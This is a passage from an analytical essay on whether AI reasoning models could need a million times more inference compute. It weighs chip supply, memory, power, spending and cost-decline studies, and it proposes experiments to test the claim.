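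People would also need to leave agents alone for longer. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Its research organisation now gets 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every human workday, but someone still has to notice when an agent has gone wrong. A person can supervise only so many agents at once, which limits how many large tasks they start.

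The cost of successful runs doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. *Compute as People*, which uses METR's earlier data, puts it at under 10% of a software engineer's cost for tasks that models complete reliably. That comparison makes the models look cheaper than they are, because it leaves out the tasks they fail at, and failed runs can be long.

Tasks can also use more compute than Binder's rate implies. At that rate, the average SemiAnalysis session would correspond to 74 hours of human work. If the average session achieved less, its agents used more compute per unit of work than Binder estimates. People can also choose to use more, for instance by having ten agents attempt the same job. An eight-hour task could reach a million times the baseline this way, but it would need as much compute as about 1,100 attempts, and for most office work there would be no reliable way to pick the best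 result.

### Five billion questions a day

Suppose a billion people each asked five questions a day, and each question used 10^20 FLOP, a million times the baseline:

- the questions would take 5 × 10^29 FLOP a day;
- dividing by 86,400 seconds gives 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP/s;
- at 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, this requires about 19 billion H100s.

At 10% of peak, the more usual rate for inference, the questions would need 58 billion chips.

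Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. Nineteen billion is about 1,200 times the number running. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and if it triples again in 2026, 19 billion will still be about 400 times the number running.

If companies used all 16 million chips only to answer those five billion questions, each question could use about 830 times the baseline, or 280 times if the chips ran at 10% of peak. In practice much less compute is available, because companies use many of the chips for research, training, and recommending posts and advertisements. So the chips of 2025 could support ordinary questions that use perhaps tens or hundreds of times the baseline, but not a million times.

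The world could much more easily supply the compute for a small number of enormous projects. If each project took as much compute as Binder estimates for Navier–Stokes, a thousand of them would take about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, so the thousand projects would need about as much compute as one such training run. Spread over a year, they would occupy about 200,000 H100s running at 10% of peak, or 1.3% of the chips running at the end of 2025.

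### Demand is growing faster than supply

Even without a millionfold increase, AI companies are short of chips. In March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic had told subscribers that they would reach their limits faster at peak hours. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power, told the magazine that companies seemed to prefer limits to higher prices, so that everyone could still use the product.

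Epoch AI tried to measure the gap in May. It estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters. The estimate was between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the inputs. Epoch AI estimated demand by extending the token use of engineers at Apple and employees at Meta to every software developer who uses AI daily, which gave between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

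These ranges overlap, so they don't establish a shortage on their own. Blackwell chips are also only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. At short and medium input lengths, they could meet even the highest demand estimate, but at 128,000 tokens of input they would fall well short of it. Epoch AI's stronger evidence is that demand is growing roughly tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. But it doesn't know which models produced all those tokens. If small models account for most of the growth, the load on the chips has risen less than the token count.

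Later figures make supply look better for agents. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) that inference also depends on memory and the links between chips, so capacity can grow faster than raw computing power. Still, if demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, demand more than doubles relative to capacity every year.

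| | Growth per year | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 15 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3 | 12 |
| Capacity to run a fixed model | 3.4 | 11 |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 | 9 |
| Token demand | 10 | 6 |

The top row is from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and the second is Epoch AI's average since 2022. The rates are consistent because sales, total stock and useful output are different quantities. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock must eventually slow to that rate, since new chips will make up most of the stock. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow as well, so nine years is close to a best case for a millionfold increase in total capacity.

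If a billion people use AI now, adding everyone else would multiply the number of users by only eight. The remaining factor of 125,000 in a millionfold increase would have to come from people and agents starting more tasks, or from each task using more compute.

*There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, a blog post, imagines a humanoid robot for every person who is awake, with each robot taking in 3 million tokens per second through cameras and touch sensors. Serving them all would take four million times the AI capacity in use today. Most of that demand comes from treating each eye as an 8K camera and giving the model all 60 frames per second in full detail. Gemini, Google's model, normally samples video at one frame per second and low resolution, which takes about 3,600 times fewer tokens. A working robot would need more than that, but it is hard to see why it would need a large language model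 to process every pixel. Processing a camera feed also isn't a reasoning task, so even a world full of such robots would only weakly support Huang's forecast.

### Memory, power and money

Chips serving agents often run out of memory before they run out of arithmetic capacity, because they have to keep each session's cached text in memory. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so the median SemiAnalysis request would need about 5 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has room for about 2,600 of these sessions after loading the model. It also has to reread all 5 gigabytes of a session for every pass that generates new tokens. This is why making inputs 16 times longer, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, reduces Epoch AI's estimate of world output 40-fold.

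Fast memory also limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many agents the resulting hardware could run. Running day and night, agents using the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. Agents using DeepSeek's V4-Pro could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. *Compute as People* gives a far lower estimate, that existing chips could replace only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers. All of these estimates of how many workers a chip is worth warrant caution.

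Li and Bye's lower range, which corresponds to between 33 million and 167 million agents running continuously, gives a useful middle case. At 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, each agent would take 165 days to write 500 million tokens. Together the agents could complete between 70 million and 370 million tasks of that size a year. A scientist or engineer might run one occasionally, but answering five billion questions a day at that length would take at least 5,000 times as many agents.

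Power is a harder limit for the five-billion-question scenario. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 19 billion chips would draw about 21 terawatts, around six times the world's average electricity generation. Each question would use about 100 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in three or four days. More efficient chips will reduce the power needed, but they would have to do the same work with about 400 times less power to fit within the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic has projected the US AI industry will need by 2028.

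The industry already treats power as scarce. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, now rates hardware by how many agents it can run per megawatt. Heim points out that suppliers can't expand as fast as software companies would like. Gas turbine makers had a decade of flat sales before AI companies asked for several times their usual output. Chip factories are so expensive that companies won't build one unless they are sure of having customers.

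The compute also has to be paid for. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and this spending already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Their spending has been growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, annual AI spending would reach $14 trillion after five more years, more than a tenth of what the world now produces. Spending could grow that fast only if AI greatly sped up the rest of the economy.

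Customer demand would have to justify the spending. Li and Bye calculate that if leading AI companies' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But the hardware they project could bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion at current prices, even with only a fifth of it serving paying customers. The shortage could therefore turn into a glut if people can't find enough work for the agents. A person who asked five questions a day, each using a million times more compute, would spend $1,300 a day at $260 per question, the lowest of the earlier rental estimates. Prices for a given level of ability are falling quickly, but they would have to fall much further before an ordinary user would pay for that.

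### Steps that have to wait

More chips don't always make a task finish sooner. Quilici and colleagues represent each agent session as a graph, where an arrow between two requests means the second can't start until the first has finished. In one example, an agent starts four subagents. Two finish after 20 and 23 seconds, and the agent uses their results at 25 seconds. The other two take 46 and 50 seconds, so the request that needs their results goes out only at 52 seconds. Speeding up the first two subagents wouldn't make that last request go out sooner.

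Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and n agents split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s at 5%, a hundred agents finish the job about 17 times faster than one, and 10,000 agents finish it just under 20 times faster, which is the limit for any number of agents. The extra 9,900 agents can still be useful for trying other approaches, but they save hardly any time.

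Most of the recorded coding sessions had little parallel work, since only 44% used any subagents. The median gap between one request and the next was 3.84 seconds, mostly spent running the agent's tools. A session of 425 sequential requests, each generating 444 tokens at 100 tokens per second, would take about 59 minutes. An infinitely fast model would reduce this only to 27 minutes, because the tools would take just as long.

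Delay matters most for ordinary questions, because someone is usually waiting for the answer. A single chain of reasoning at 100 tokens per second produces 6,000 tokens in a minute, 12 times the baseline. Using a million times the baseline in that minute would require about 83,000 chains running at once, and some way to choose or combine their results. If the user can leave the job running for eight hours, about 170 chains are enough. Ordinary tasks that grow anywhere near a millionfold are therefore much more likely to be jobs that people leave running overnight than questions they wait on.

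## Do better models cancel the increase?

The estimates of supply and demand so far assume that a task needs a fixed amount of compute, but that amount usually falls quickly once a model can do the task. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI at about $4,560 a task. A year later, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, nearly 400 times less. A plan to run millions of tasks based on o3's cost would therefore have greatly overestimated the number of chips needed.

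### Price, tokens and FLOP fall at different rates

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain lists where such savings come from. Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one, so each token takes fewer operations. One method is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a model or process that uses more compute. Training can also shorten a model's reasoning, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Engineers also learn to use each chip more efficiently, and new chips perform more operations per dollar.

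Only some of these improvements reduce FLOP. A model that reasons half as long uses about half as many operations, whereas a cheaper chip lowers only the price. Speculative decoding, which is on Denain's list, even adds operations. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The system wastes some work on drafts that the large model rejects, but it saves time by reading the large model's parameters from memory less often.

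The measures diverged widely on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, a nearly ninefold drop. But each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so Denain puts the fall in total cost at roughly threefold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far FLOP fell, because the company doesn't publish the size of either model. If a GPT-5.2 token costs three times as much because it takes three times the arithmetic, FLOP also fell about threefold, but if OpenAI was just charging a higher margin, FLOP may have fallen almost ninefold.

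Giving an agent fewer tokens to read can make it more expensive to run. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in an agent's tool results. The bill rose 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### How search results become training data

Developers can use an expensive search to make later searches unnecessary:

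1. Run the search on problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Keep the answers that pass.
3. Train a model to produce those answers directly.
4. Use the improved model to search harder problems.

AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and the gain can be very large. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a million attempts, so it needs about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of solving one. If training on solutions to similar problems raises its success rate to one in a hundred, it needs only about 300 attempts.

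DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives a measured example of the third step. The company trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them chains of reasoning from R1's development. A model with 7 billion parameters then scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, which uses about five times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without R1's examples, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. That model scored 47.0%, while a model of the same size trained on the examples scored 72.6%. Models of this size evidently learn more from R1's reasoning than from reinforcement learning, at least with the amount of training that DeepSeek used.

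The original search still takes compute, but that compute is spread across many later users. Say a search takes 10^20 FLOP per problem, a million times the one-shot baseline, and developers run it on 10,000 problems, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. If the resulting model can answer similar questions with 10^16 FLOP each, then after about 10,000 questions the total compute, leaving aside training, matches what separate searches would have used. After a million questions, it is about a hundredth of what they would have used. Jones measured a similar tradeoff between training and search in Hex.

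So the compute savings depend on similar problems coming up again. Nobody needs to solve Navier–Stokes a second time, because anyone can look up the proof. The 130 billion tokens will reduce the compute needed for later work only if the methods in them carry over to other problems. The loop also depends on the verifier, because if wrong answers pass the check in the second step, the next model learns to give them on its first attempt.

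### AlphaCode: from a million samples to a hundred

DeepMind's AlphaCode, which entered programming contests in 2022, generated up to a million programs for each problem. It threw out those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, was built on Google's Gemini Pro and needed about 100 programs per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million, according to DeepMind's technical report of December 2023.

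That is a 10,000-fold reduction in samples in under two years. The reduction in FLOP is uncertain because Google hasn't published Gemini Pro's size. If each sample took ten times as many FLOP as before, total FLOP fell 1,000-fold.

But DeepMind still generated up to a million samples per problem with AlphaCode 2, rather than 100. It used the better model to solve more problems with the same number of samples, and AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems in DeepMind's test, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. DeepMind described the system as too costly to operate at scale.

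### Measuring the price of a fixed score

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI's David Roodman and Luke Emberson tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. A model can often score higher with more spending, so each model has a curve of cost against performance. Epoch AI overlaid these curves and took the lowest cost for each score at each date, as Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026) explains. The cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

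The best-known example comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Lynette Bye estimate that scoring 75% cost $0.30 a question in January 2025. They name the model as o3 but give the release date of o3-mini. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

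This is roughly 80-fold a year, far above the average, partly because costs fall fastest when a score is new. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrive at a lower figure. The group, based at MIT, multiplied the tokens that models used on each benchmark by the lowest prices on archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

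log(price of running the benchmark) = β0 + β1 × performance + β2 × time

where β2 measures how quickly the price changes for models of equal performance. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On practice AIME problems it fell 11.7-fold, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, 4.7-fold. The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include no fall at all.

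To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models. Any company can run these, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware. On GPQA Diamond, their price fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Dividing by that leaves a 3.2-fold annual decline from what the researchers call algorithmic progress. This broad term covers better training data and distillation, and presumably also software that keeps chips busier without reducing the number of operations.

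An economist's price index, from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), shows a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, and it didn't fall at all in 2026. The index covers the whole market, whereas the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a score. Because it measures the price per token, it also leaves out savings from shorter reasoning. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and found no clear decline, but the token counts all came from one measurement in the summer of 2026. They covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so Zhu doesn't treat the result as a test of the 13-fold figure.

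Zhu's index raises a serious problem for all these studies, because six of its main benchmarks showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of the three statistical methods it reduced the estimated annual price decline by 0.4 to 0.5 in logarithmic terms, about as much as the headline decline. If a small model scores well because it has memorised the answers, the price of that score has fallen much further than the price of the ability it is meant to measure.

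### A factor of a million in 5.4 years?

If the cost of a task falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes for a millionfold cost to fall to the cost of a one-shot answer today is

years = log(1,000,000) / log(r)

| What falls | Fall per year | Years to cancel a factor of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 5.4 |
| Price of a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 6.0 to 8.6 |
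| Algorithmic part of that fall (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3-fold | 12.6 |
| List price per token at fixed capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 27 |

If prices fell 13-fold a year, 500 million Fable 5.2 tokens, which now cost $20,000, would cost two cents in 5.4 years. A run as large as the Navier–Stokes one, which would have cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price, would cost $6.50 by early 2032.

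The slowdown that Roodman and Bye found makes 5.4 years look optimistic for any particular task. If the decline slows steadily from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold over the first two years and then stays there, cancelling a millionfold increase would take about seven years. The third row fits Huang's forecast better, because he was forecasting compute rather than price, and cheaper hardware and thinner margins lower the price of a task without reducing the number of operations it needs.

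None of these studies followed a task that began with a millionfold budget. The nearest cases are AlphaCode and ARC-AGI, where the resources needed fell faster than 13-fold a year by the measures available. But developers were trying hard to pass these tests. Denain warns that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, and that there is probably a size below which no model can work well as a general agent. The resources needed for a long research project may therefore fall more slowly than those needed for a benchmark question.

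### Ord: a cost that recurs with every use

A fall in the price of last year's abilities doesn't help someone who needs this year's best model. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress depends heavily on inference, and that this matters because the cost of inference can't be spread over more users. A $100 million training run adds ten cents to each of a billion answers, but only one cent to each of ten billion. If longer reasoning adds ten cents to each answer, that amount stays the same however many answers there are.

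In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the improvement due to training from the improvement due to longer reasoning. The analysis compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumes was its starting point. The reasoning model's scores rise along a straight line as tokens increase on a logarithmic scale. Ord extends that line back to the earlier model's token count, which estimates the score the reasoning model would get without extra tokens. Ord credits the difference between that score and the earlier model's score to training, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

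| Test | Points gained at equal tokens | Points gained from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The MATH result took up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for extra inference. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that as companies run out of cheap ways to scale up training, progress will slow and more of it will raise the cost of each use.

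This is good evidence about how the first reasoning models improved, but the split between the two sources is partly a convention. The earlier Sonnet couldn't have made good use of 30 times more tokens, so both parts of the gain required training. Ord's division is useful for working out who pays, since users pay for every token, but it is less useful for predicting how much the next round of training will achieve.

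### Where Denain disagrees

Denain accepts much of this. He agrees that if a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference often improves results more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning. He also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that the cost per use can be significant when an ability first appears.

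He mainly disagrees about how long that cost lasts. He estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a complex job that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Declines in that range would cancel Ord's 30-fold increase in tokens on MATH in about a year and a half to two years.

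Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its charts, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few unlabelled points. In a different, much smaller-scale study, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently in 2024, when it was still a small part of the cost of training.

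Gundlach and colleagues' data help explain why they and Ord see the same progress so differently. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured improvement was associated with higher spending, close to Ord's 63%. On AIME, though, the best scores rose only 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost, while Ord attributes 92% of the gain to extra tokens. Ord compared two models released only months apart, before prices had much time to fall, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half. During that period, a model that cost ten cents to run on AIME could match the score a one-dollar model had reached about three months earlier.

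Ord and Denain can both be right about existing models, because Ord describes the cost of an ability when it is new and Denain describes how that cost changes afterwards. They disagree about whether future training will keep making each token more useful, or whether each advance will need so many more tokens that the newest abilities stay expensive even as the old ones become cheap. Ord notes that the large labs could measure this much more easily than outsiders.

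### Cheaper answers, more questions

Falling costs can raise total use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption.

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* describes an example from CatalystNeuro, a small research company. The company wanted to know how often scientists reuse the datasets in a public archive of brain recordings, which meant having a model read around 10,000 papers. In March 2026 the job would have cost several thousand dollars, so only a sample was realistic. By August it cost a little over $100, and the company could have the model read every paper. Because the price fell, the company's spending on the full job rose from nothing to just over $100.

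However, more use doesn't always mean more compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA figures, the price of a fixed task falls 5.3-fold a year, and algorithms account for about 3.2-fold of that. If the algorithmic gain comes entirely from using fewer operations, total compute rises only if the number of tasks grows more than 3.2-fold a year, and total spending rises only if it grows more than 5.3-fold. Between those two rates, compute rises while spending falls.

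So far, total compute and spending both seem to be rising. Epoch AI's estimate that token demand grows about tenfold a year already reflects any savings from shorter reasoning, so models would have to shrink tenfold a year to keep total compute flat. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. That figure includes training and research, and Anthropic has been gaining customers quickly, so we can't infer from it how much the average customer spends.

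Agents probably strengthen the rebound. A person can ask only so many questions in a day, but Huxiu points out that an agent given a single goal can make hundreds of model calls with nobody watching.

### Is spending per task rising or falling?

A fixed task gets cheaper over time, but Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of setting a record on a benchmark has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. In their illustration, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but one more percentage point takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Across all the models in their data, including those that didn't set records, the cost of running a benchmark stayed about the same or rose.

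People have also been giving models bigger tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents fixing software bugs used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and that most of the agents' tokens were input. A programmer who used to ask about one function and now hands over the whole bug uses far more tokens per task, even though neither task needs more tokens than it did before. Some of the extra tokens are wasted. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reviews studies in which accuracy peaked at a moderate cost and failed attempts cost more than successful ones. Agents in these studies opened the same files repeatedly or kept working after they had found a solution that worked.

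Comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same work is one way to account for the size of a task. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that "inference scaling" should refer only to gains from spending more relative to the human cost. If a model does a ten-hour job at ten times the cost of a one-hour job, it uses more compute per task but is no less competitive with a person.

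In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord finds moderate evidence that this ratio is getting worse. He used a METR chart of how the length of task a model can handle grows with its budget. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as Ord's figure for a human engineer. The evidence is weak, as he partly acknowledges. The chart covers few models, and its costs for OpenAI's newer models are estimates based on the prices of o1, an older and expensive model. Dividing a budget by a time horizon can also overstate the cost, because the budget has to be large enough for the longest tasks that a model sometimes completes, and this can be many times what the model spends on a task of typical length. The much lower estimate in *Compute as People* avoids this problem by using the actual cost of successful runs.

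For the hardest tasks, the budget depends on what developers are willing to spend, and cheaper computing doesn't give them a reason to spend less. Suppose OpenAI kept its budget for one problem at $6.5 million while hardware got 30% cheaper each year. After 5.4 years, the same money would buy about seven times as many operations, and better models would accomplish much more with each one. If the budget itself grew threefold a year, the slowest rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the cost of benchmark records, it would reach $2.4 billion in the same time. Very few problems are worth that much, so the largest budgets will probably grow more slowly than the cost of benchmark records has.

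## What measurements would support or refute the claim?

Huang said that future models "could" need a million times more compute. No observation can refute that, because even if every task in 2035 used less than a thousand times the one-shot baseline, models could still need more in 2036. One example is enough to confirm it, and the Navier–Stokes run qualifies if the baseline is a short answer. A claim that models "will need" that much by a stated date is more useful because it can be refuted. It would be false if tasks didn't use that much compute by then, or if they did but would have succeeded with far less.

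### Putting a number and a date on it

A testable version has to fix a baseline, a threshold and a date.

| Quantity | Statement | Baseline | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest task | By the end of 2030, someone solves a problem with a run of at least 10^25 FLOP | One ARC-AGI puzzle at o3's higher setting, about 10^19 FLOP | About 15 times Binder's estimate for Navier–Stokes |
| Typical task | By the end of 2030, the median paid agent task uses at least 10^20 FLOP | A one-shot answer, 10^14 FLOP | Over four years of human work per task, at Binder's average rate |
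| Total demand | By the end of 2030, the world uses a million times more inference compute per day than in February 2025 | The world total in February 2025 | Growth of about 11-fold every year |

The first row starts from o3 because a threshold of 10^20 FLOP would test nothing, now that several projects have probably passed it.

"Task" also needs a definition, because the token count depends on where a task starts and ends. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of logs from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The median call to a model had 68,000 tokens of input. The median turn, which is everything the agent does after one message from the user, had 228,000, and the average weekday session had 1.2 to 1.7 million. A fair rule would count all the work from the user's first instruction until they accept the result or give up, including subagents and retries.

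### One model, seven budgets

The most informative experiment would keep the model fixed and change only its budget. Researchers would choose hard problems that a program can check, then give the model 10^14 FLOP per problem, then 10^15, and so on up to 10^20. Hariri and colleagues define the curve this would produce as

G(B) = average score of the answer returned with budget B

The definition counts only the answer that the system returns, so a system gets no credit for finding the right answer if it submits another one. The definition also allows the curve to fall as the budget grows. Hariri and colleagues want researchers to report the verifier, the stopping rule and the uncertainty, and to list separately any resources that don't convert into a common unit. Processor time for simulations or proof checking would then appear beside the model's FLOP. Choosing an answer can also take a lot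 of compute. Some methods compare every pair of candidates, which requires about 500 billion comparisons for a million candidates.

The choice of problems could decide the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that extra compute helps most when a model is competent at a task but hasn't mastered it. A test using only such problems would overstate the support for Huang's claim. The researchers should pick the problems before any expensive runs, include some that the model has failed thousands of times, and publish every failure.

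Running 100 problems once at each of the seven budgets would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of what the Navier–Stokes output took on the same baseline model. This would cost $29,000 to $88,000 at the earlier rental estimates, or about $2.2 million at Fable 5.2's list price, so a developer could do it much more easily than a university. A score on 100 problems has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a 5-point gain from one tenfold step could easily be noise, but a 30-point gain over six steps would be much larger than the error.

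### The closest existing test

The UK's AI Security Institute has run a smaller version. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with inference budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and they replaced older parts of the text with a summary when it grew too long. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and in the rest they gave no feedback.

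| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Points gained | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
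| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues raised the TerminalBench budget only 37% above the usual level, yet they say there is little room for improvement beyond that usual level. All six models were still improving at the limit, and the gain per tenfold increase in budget is one of the steepest in the table. On HealthBench, by contrast, a 625-fold increase produced almost no improvement.

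The FrontierMath result is less reliable because it uses only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score rises by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured between half the budget and the full budget. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs, so a single success in that range amounts to a rise of 5.5 points per tenfold increase.

Runs also get credit in these scores if any submission was right, so the scores are closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would get. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The budgets were also too small to test a millionfold increase. The largest, for a simulated cyberattack, was 100 million tokens, including input. On the baseline model, that is at most 200,000 times the compute of a one-shot answer, and far less if a cache supplied most of the input.

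### What each view predicts

| View | Same model, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP | A model released a year later |
|---|---|---|
| More compute keeps helping | Gains several points per tenfold | Needs almost as much compute for the same score |
| Returns stop early | Gains nothing beyond noise | Also levels off, perhaps at a higher score |
| Better models replace compute | Gains several points per tenfold | Reaches the same score with 10^18 FLOP or less |

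The experiment needs a second model because the first and last views predict the same curve for a single model. If the later model matched the earlier model's results with little compute, Huang would still be right that reasoning models "could" need millions of times more, but the need would have lasted only a year.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* says that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, which is the early-plateau view. Its trend line averages the ten best models at each token budget, so the models may differ from one budget to the next, and the line doesn't show where any single model stops improving. The same chart shows newer models scoring higher with the same number of tokens, which fits the last row equally well.

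Some errors seem very hard to fix with more compute. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tested five series of models that answer questions about images, and classed 34% of question-series pairs as "ceiling bound". In the quarter of settings with the most compute, accuracy was still below 20% for 85% of these pairs. But compute depended partly on model size, so this isn't a test of a fixed model at different compute budgets either.

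McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of model generations gives mixed support to the idea that better models replace compute. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, but they used significantly fewer output tokens per solved task on only four. FrontierMath was one of the exceptions, which seems to contradict the nearly ninefold fall in tokens that Epoch AI found there. The results probably differ because Epoch AI ran the newer model at low effort and the older one at high effort, while McFadyen and colleagues set every model to high effort. Newer models may therefore save tokens only when set to a lower effort.

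### Repeating a success for less

To find out whether a costly success needed its whole budget, a developer could:

1. save the model, along with everything it could read and every hint that people gave it;
2. run it again several times at the full budget and at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of it;
3. find the budget at which half the runs succeed;
4. repeat this with later models that haven't seen the answer.

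Ten runs at a tenth of the original run's budget would together use as much compute as the original. If all ten fail, the chance of success at the smaller budget is probably below 26% (at 95% confidence). If most succeed, the original run used far more compute than it needed. Repeating the run at full budget would show how lucky the first success was.

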